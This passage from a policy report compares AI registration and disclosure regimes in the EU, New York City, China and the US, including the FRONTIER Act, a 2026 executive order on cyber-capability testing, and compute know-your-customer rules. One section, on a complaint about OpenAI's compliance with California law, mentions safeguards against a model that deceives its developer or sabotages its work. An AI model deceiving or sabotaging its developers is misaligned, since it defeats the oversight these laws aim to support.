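The developer can contest the classification in the same filing by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, and the developer can ask for a review six months later. Training a model with just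 under 10^25 operations is therefore a less reliable way to avoid these duties than it would be under a fixed cut-off.

The EU rules leave two gaps. Developers count their own operations, and the guidelines accept estimates with a 30% error margin, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than the 10^25 threshold. The duties also apply only to companies that put a model on the European market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research may not have to notify anyone.

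The duty to notify began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act requires it to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, but not the notifications or the arguments against classification. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it estimated were above the threshold, which gives a rough idea of how many filings to expect. Developers may not have notified the Commission of all of them yet, because the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

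### The European database of high-risk systems

The EU's other register is for AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, which are used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, school admissions, lending and policing. Providers must enter these systems in a database before putting them on the market. Most entries will be public, but those for police and migration authorities' systems go in a closed section.

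A provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk even though it is used in one of these areas. The Act allows this if the system does not significantly affect decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

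As originally passed, the Act required a provider that claimed this exemption to write down its reasons and still register the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration and keeping only the written assessment. It argued that companies should not have to file paperwork about systems that pose little risk, and that authorities could still ask for the assessment, though they can only ask companies they know about. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that the change would make providers less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption wrongly.

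In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the duty to register exempted systems, as the objectors had wanted. They also postponed the high-risk rules for these areas from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database is unlikely to show much about compliance before 2028.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get an independent auditor to check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city does not collect the audits, and a company that decides the law does not apply to it leaves no record of that decision.

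*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices in October and November 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a keen job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

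These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, some of which may use no automated tool. Others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's missing audit breaks the law.

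The main reason is that the city's law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score more weight than anything else must publish an audit, but one that rents the same software and weighs the score equally with the interview need not. Applicants can't see which procedure an employer follows.

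Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. But an employer may be able to escape this law just by changing how much weight its managers officially give to a score, so the loss from redesigning its hiring process, L in the payoff model set out earlier, can be close to zero.

Publishing an audit can also harm an employer more than the city's penalties would. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the audits the researchers found, only nine were below 0.8. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit that reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

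Employers had a good reason to hide bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If the law covers a client's tool, withholding the audit is evasion. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring software is.

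### What the official audit found

The state's auditors later confirmed that the city was missing violations. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the State Comptroller's audit of the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

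The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if the employer never mentions the tool. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including training its staff and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could make the biggest difference, because they would let officials check an employer's claim that a score carries little weight.

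Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. New York City's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

New York City has a similar problem with its own software. According to City & State (2026), a state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they have bought more software.

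### Did companies hold products back?

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for phones and computers, is the best test case in China. American users got it in October 2024. Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 notice in which officials accepted the iPhone version, along with six other services that run on phones. iFeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reports that filings for iPads and Macs followed in November and that Apple planned a public launch in December, more than two years after the American launch.

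Apple clearly had to file before it could launch in China, but this requirement may not explain the whole delay. Apple's American service passes some requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, so Apple needed a Chinese partner. It chose Alibaba, which also helped it train a model for the Chinese market. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator was holding up the two companies' application because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, officials caused the delay by withholding approval, which they could not have done under a scheme that only required notice.

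European users also waited for some products, but for reasons other than the AI Act's notification duty. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Most Europeans could not have used them in their own language much earlier, so translation probably explains part of the delay.

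Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release an image-processing model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The dispute was about privacy law, since the Irish regulator had just asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' posts. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same, so it seems to have objected as much to how regulators behaved as to what the law said.

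Both companies made these announcements more than a year before the notification duty began. Five days after it took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. One release is weak evidence, but a filing due within two weeks is a small task for a company that has spent months training a model.

One of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers were also backing away from such tools. This is a loss if employers drop fair tools to avoid paying for an audit, but dropping biased ones is roughly what the city wanted.

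### Who decides, and how many file

| Scheme | Who first decides whether the law applies | What a company that stays out leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| China, public generative AI | The company, but officials can demand a filing | An app without a filing number |
| EU, very large models | The developer, by counting operations | Nothing, unless the Commission investigates |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider | An entry in the database and a written assessment |
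| New York City, hiring tools | The employer | Nothing |

China and New York City both have vague definitions, but the Chinese registers list thousands of products, while the students found only 18 audits in New York. Chinese officials tend to read the rules broadly and may shut down a company's service if it wrongly decides it is exempt. An employer in New York City that makes the same mistake will probably never be challenged. Vague wording therefore seems to increase filings where the regulator is powerful and reduce them where it is weak. The comparison is rough, since a public chatbot is much easier to notice than a score used inside a personnel department, and Chinese companies have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

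A large number of filings does not by itself show that a register is succeeding. China's regulator struggled to process its filings, and some companies may have filed only to be safe. The EU database's administrators may face the same problem if thousands of providers register harmless software as exempt.

An official in 2028 could pick a hundred exempted hiring tools from the EU database and ask for their written assessments, much as the American panel on risky pathogen research can audit scientists who say their work is safe. New York City officials would first have to find out which employers had decided that the law did not apply to them.

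## American registration rules for frontier AI developers

The federal government first required AI developers to report information, without requiring them to register. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, the DNA model that current American AI laws would probably not cover, used about 20 times that amount.

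Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reports had been confidential, so the requirement produced no public list of developers.

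State legislatures filled the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. California keeps no register, so the state may never notice a company that doesn't publish or report anything.

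Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators amended it in March 2026, bringing it close to California's law and adding the new office and the disclosure statement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a template, which a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed. In July 2026 six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the draft's part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

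### The disclosure statement, clause by clause

The registration clause in the July bill copies much of New York's (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

| | New York, from 1 January 2027 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Frontier developers with over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
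| Identity | All business names, head office, every office in the state | All business names, head office, every office in the country |
| Owners of a private company | Anyone with 5% or more, now or in the past five years | Same |
| Owners of a listed company | Anyone with 50% or more | Same |
| Contacts | Three | Three |
| Renewal | Every two years, or when details change | Every year, or when details change |
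| Fees | A share of the cost of running the whole Act | Enough to cover the cost of the register |
| Public list | Developers that have filed, without contact details | Same |
| Time to file after qualifying | None stated in the section | 90 days |
| Fine for not filing | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

The contact details are the most useful part of the registration. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when officials served it on the company, and they would lose less time if they already had a telephone number. Both texts keep contact details off the published list, which removes much of the danger that a named safety engineer could become a target. Someone might still request them under freedom of information law. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from such requests,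 but the registration clause has no similar exemption.

The ownership clause is harder to justify. The gap between 5% and 50% makes more sense given that securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. Regulators would therefore learn something new mainly about private companies, such as whether a foreign government's investment fund held 10% of one. That could matter for national security, but neither text specifies what officials would do with a list of people who sold their shares four years ago. New York's version also refers to "such owner" without introducing the term, which suggests that its drafters adapted the clause from another law.

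The renewal requirement could cause the most accidental violations. The bill requires a developer to renew its statement on the day of any "material change" to what it reported, so a private company that sold 6% of its shares to a new investor would have to file that day. It is unclear whether replacing the third contact counts as a material change. Foreign agents who had ten days to report new contracts missed the deadline more than half the time, most of them for innocent reasons. A 30-day grace period would put little burden on the regulator.

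New York's fees could exceed its fine for not filing. The state divides the cost of administering the whole RAISE Act among the large frontier developers. If that came to $5 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would owe $1 million, nearly three times a year's fines. A company caught after a year of not filing would owe both, or $1.365 million. Under the payoff model set out earlier, hiding would cost less on average if the chance of detection were below about 73%. Only an obscure developer could hope to hide, and the other registrants would have a reason to report it, since every missing company would raise their shares. The bill avoids this incentive to hide by charging only for the register itself.

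### Who has to file

The two money thresholds cover different companies. Suppose a carmaker with $50 billion in yearly sales spends $200 million developing a general-purpose model just above 10^26 operations. It would have to file in New York, because the state counts all of its revenue. It would not have to file under the bill, because it had spent far less than $1 billion on AI. Exempting it seems reasonable if the aim is to watch companies that train one large model after another, but less so if the aim is to know who holds a dangerous model.

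The bill also misses start-ups with rich investors and no customers, as New York's revenue test does. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a frontier model, the bill would cover it much earlier than New York would, but only after it had earned $50 million over three years. The bill's revenue test seems to add nothing useful to its spending test here, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to register.

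*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, describes the bill's three tiers. Every frontier developer must provide transparency and incident reports. "Large" developers must also register, publish a framework and hire an annual auditor. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, face continuing checks by a licensed outside body. The sponsors presented the tiers as a way to fit the requirements to a developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But emergency orders can apply to a frontier developer in any tier, and the register would leave out the smaller developers, whose addresses officials are least likely to know. A free, one-page filing for the lowest tier would fix this, though it would also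 cover people who are easier to deter.

A new under secretary of commerce would be in charge and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether to raise them. The bill says each threshold should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and chips. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that required 10^26 operations in 2026 would require 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028. The under secretary would then know that the law was missing dangerous models but could only tell Congress.

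The one-way rule protects small developers from a regulator who keeps widening the register, as Russia's did over ten years. It also addresses the risk that a fixed threshold would cover many unremarkable models, since the number trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow quickly. California takes a middle course, in which a state agency recommends changes to the definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

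### What it costs not to file

The bill's fine of $10,000 a day adds up to $3.65 million a year. The smallest company the bill covers spends $1 billion on AI over three years, or an average of $333 million a year, so a year of fines is about 1.1% of its yearly AI spending. For a company at the bottom of the "very large" tier, it is about 0.1%. New York's fines add up to $365,000 a year, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file there.

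These are small sums for such companies, but filing is cheap too. If preparing the federal statement cost $50,000 and the fee were negligible, filing would cost less than the expected penalty for a year without filing, $3.65 million if detected, once the chance of detection passed 1.4%. For a developer that announces its models to the press, that chance is close to 100%. But a company that would be embarrassed to disclose its owners might accept the $3.65 million penalty to keep them secret.

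The penalty may be much larger than $10,000 a day. The bill's section on transparency and reporting, which includes the duty to register, also sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of "this section" by a frontier developer, and counts each day as a separate violation. The maximum fine for a year without a statement would then be $365 million, more than the smallest covered company spends on AI in a year.

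A court could decide that failing to register carries only the $10,000 fine, or that the $1 million penalty can apply as well. Judges usually assume that a specific rule displaces a general one, and Congress would have had little reason to write the smaller fine if the larger one already applied. But the two can coexist, since the $1 million is a ceiling and the $10,000 is a fixed amount that follows automatically. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists registration among the section's duties and then mentions only the $1 million penalty. The argument for the smaller fine alone seems better, but a company's lawyers would have to warn it about the larger one. New York's section more clearly allows penalties to add up, because it imposes its fine "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act.

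Congress could settle this with a few words. Until it did, the penalty a developer faced would be uncertain by a factor of 100, and the possibility of the higher amount would mostly deter late filing and mistakes. A company determined to hide its owners would care more about the chance of being caught than about the size of the penalty.

### Why this is more than a notice duty

Under an ordinary notice duty, a person who fails to file breaks the filing rule, but their work remains lawful. Under New York's ban on operating without a current statement and a paid fee, which the bill copies, a developer whose statement lapses cannot lawfully train its next model or run its existing one for the hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it.

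The bill lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce any part of the section, so a judge could in principle order a company to stop training until it filed its registration form. Customers' contracts often require a supplier to comply with the law, and insurers may refuse to cover unlawful operations. A company that filed three days late after a share sale would probably face none of these consequences, but its lawyers would still have to plan for them.

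The ban could also turn registration into licensing without any change to the statute. New York's statement must contain "all the information required by the office", not just the names and owners that the section lists. If the office required test results and treated statements without them as incomplete, it could stop a model. China's regulator did something similar when it withheld acceptance of chatbot filings until it was satisfied. Unlike China's regulator, New York's office would have to defend such a step in court, and nothing suggests that it plans to take one. The federal text leaves less room for this because it fixes the statement's contents and lets the under secretary prescribe only its form and manner.

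The ban gives the law force against a company willing to pay the fine. A simpler rule could keep that force by making the work unlawful only after a developer had ignored a written warning from officials for, say, 30 days. The bill already gives developers 90 days to file after they first qualify, which helps and also weakens the constitutional objection to requiring registration before acting.

### A voluntary scheme with secret criteria

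While legislators debated public registers, the Trump administration took a different approach. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyberattack capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

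A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

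The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). They reportedly finished early that month but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear which models it covered.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, makes the fullest case that the scheme amounts to licensing. It bases this argument on a sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said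 the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

OpenAI behaved like a company that needed permission, having just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market. It agreed to a short delay of twelve days, and Anthropic has since returned to offering Fable models to the public. Still, in the payoff model, a scheme with no formal penalty can work like a licence if the same officials can impose a ruinous penalty under another law.

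Conner's argument is weaker as a description of a settled system, because it depends mainly on two companies in one month. The export controls were a response to a particular model's abilities, and another administration might also have restricted that model. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials have ever told a developer not to release a model under the framework itself. Still, the pressure on companies has continued. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, although Congress has not passed a law requiring them to do so.

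### What secrecy does to clarity and chill

A developer can tell before training starts whether a compute threshold will require it to file, but it cannot tell this from the classified tests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Under these tests, q, the payoff model's term for the developer's estimate of the chance that the rule covers it, could be almost anything.

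Big developers will probably respond by submitting everything. They have staff with security clearances, and a 30-day review is less trouble for them than a dispute with the Commerce Department. This defensive filing would have NSA analysts testing many models that pose no unusual danger. Smaller companies have a harder choice. One that builds tools for finding software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do, might drop a feature because it could not tell whether the feature would trigger NSA testing. Foreign developers have another reason to stay away, since Ropes & Gray expects that giving a model to an American intelligence agency may cause them trouble at home. No one has measured any of these effects.

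Secrecy also has an advantage. If the government published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as French firms reported 49 employees, and hostile governments would learn which abilities most worry American officials. Publishing the threshold would not give developers complete certainty, because nobody knows how a model will score until it exists.

A mixed rule would keep most of that advantage. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold based on computing power or capability, alongside classified tests. Companies below the threshold would know they had nothing to do, while those above it would expect a test without knowing its contents. The order already lets developers ask about a particular model, but, as with FARA's advisory opinions, they must first reveal their plans to the authority.

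### The first year under California's law

California is so far the only state with a record of how frontier developers act under a law written for them. The largest companies published frameworks around the time the law took effect. Most had little trouble doing so because they had already published similar documents voluntarily.

The first prominent complaint came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's published framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only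 when a model combined strong hacking abilities with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model had. It said it was confident it had complied. Critics answered that OpenAI should have corrected the wording before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published a promise that they could compare with its conduct. But the law's weakness is that it holds a company to its own promises, so a developer that writes a precise framework takes a larger legal risk than one that writes a vague one. The federal bill takes almost the same approach, although it would also let the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

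A register would not have helped with this dispute, since everybody knew who had built the model. Compliance with a registration rule is much simpler to judge, because a current statement is either on file or not. That is a good reason to keep registration separate from safety commitments. If legislators put safety promises into the disclosure statement, a dispute over one ambiguous sentence could become a dispute over whether the company was lawfully running its models at all. Official figures on incidents in California will start to appear in 2027, but they will be anonymous, so they will be of little use for judging any one company's compliance.

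### Objections from open-model developers

Developers who publish their models' weights have opposed several of these laws. They objected most strongly to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and made them liable for some harms. Meta and others argued that the bill would discourage publishing weights, because a developer cannot control copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 dropped both provisions. In 2025 the AI Alliance, a group that includes IBM, Meta and Hugging Face, told New York legislators that the RAISE bill was unworkable. That objection predates the March 2026 amendments.

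The old objection does not apply to a disclosure statement, because a company can give its address even if it cannot recall its model. A newer problem affects people who modify open models. The federal bill counts the compute for "the original training run" plus any fine-tuning a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a student fine-tunes it for Welsh over a weekend. On one reading, the student's model also used more than 10^26 operations, so the student is a frontier developer. The student would fall below the money thresholds for registration. But the lowest tier has no money threshold, so the student would have to publish a transparency report or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

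Congress almost certainly does not intend this, and a court could avoid it by holding that the student did not train the original model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A similar sentence in the bill would remove volunteers' best argument against it.

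The administration's voluntary scheme mostly leaves open models alone. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that this puts the focus on how officials will deal with powerful open models from Chinese companies. A disclosure rule would also be hard to apply to these models, since a Chinese company with no American office has little to fear from a daily fine, and people anywhere can keep running weights it has already published.

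### Where the laws and bills stand

California's law is in force, and the registration duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The federal bill has not become law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had passed a committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

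The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It does not list registration, so New York might have had to argue that its register was not a transparency rule.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, has since produced a revised version. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on, although the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues also describe two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is full licensing. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a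 release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could end up filing similar statements with New York, Illinois and the federal government on different renewal dates.

The staffing of a federal register is also unsettled. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text created the under secretary who would receive the filings in a single line of its definitions, but gave that official 180 days to write several sets of regulations. If the office opened late, it would have the same trouble as the FARA Unit, which for years had too few people to pursue those who did not file.

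New York and Illinois will start requiring statements on 1 January 2027. Any federal bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

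## Identifying the customers of computing providers

A register depends on developers coming forward, and unknown developers have the least reason to do so. But a company without its own data centre has to rent computing power, and few firms sell it on the scale that large models need. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore proposes making the sellers responsible for identifying these customers. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, and cloud companies would apply know-your-customer rules to anyone buying more than that. They would check the customer's identity and owners, ask what the computing was for, watch for unexpected changes in use, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because they had links to a company on a US trade blacklist.

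Egan and Heim expected few customers to notice an identification requirement. They suggested applying it first to orders at least the size of GPT-4's training run, which cost an estimated $50 million. Orders that large go through a sales team, so the provider already knows who is paying. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

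### What a provider can and cannot see

Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they can estimate how much computing a customer has bought. A customer that rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days could use them to perform at most about 8 × 10^25 operations. A model's final training run would use less, because chips rarely run at full speed and developers use much of their computing for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that total development computing is two to four times that of the final run. Billing records are still useful for checking the figure a developer reports.

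Providers cannot easily tell what a customer is doing from the number of chips it uses, because training a new model and running an existing one for millions of users can both occupy thousands. They can look at how a customer has connected the chips and how long it uses them, but privacy terms usually stop them from reading its code or data, and some sell "confidential computing" that makes this impossible. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, providers could not see what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification of customers' workloads as unsolved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that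 classifiers can work with cooperative customers, but that nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to evade them.

The scheme also adds little where the developer is its own provider. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider checks them. Egan and Heim suggested extending the duties to in-house computing, but that would amount to self-reporting. The scheme would mainly help by identifying customers the government doesn't already know about.

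### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

The idea of identifying cloud customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

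In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers were foreign, a company would have had to ask all of them.

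The proposal appears to have gone no further, and the AI reports lost their basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. His 2021 order on customer identification remained in force, but it did not by itself require providers to do anything.

Export law did not fill the gap, because it did not treat selling computing power over the internet as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. An American company that could not ship a chip to Beijing could therefore let a customer in Beijing remotely use the same kind of chip in Singapore.

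The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, would change this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that the Act would let the Bureau regulate remote access to advanced computing where national security or foreign policy is at risk. The bill was still before Congress when that paper appeared in September, and two months later the Bureau found a way to act without it.

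### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau's interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the public first saw it. An interim final rule applies while the government collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Its main requirement is that anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, must get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to certain companies. These companies have headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and Cuba. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers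 after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian company may doubt that American law binds it, but it has a reason to comply because it will want more American chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting them for a year would cost about $13 million.

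This threshold is far below the size that New York's register covers. Even at full capacity, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which did not pass, defined a "covered data center" by a capacity equal to about 100,000 H100s. The new threshold is about 130 times lower, although the bill counted a site's whole capacity and the new rule counts only what the site provides to the listed companies.

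Small customers may count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes the 12 million as an aggregate across "companies", at one data centre or several linked ones. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold, and dropping three of them would bring it back under.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The customer restriction also does not apply when online shops and social networks use chips for recommendation systems.

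The rule requires cloud companies to know their customers well enough to satisfy their chip suppliers. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it doesn't ask them to send the government a list of foreign customers. The rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), requires "robust due diligence" that covers indirect ownership. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) adds that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose ownership information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

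### The security case

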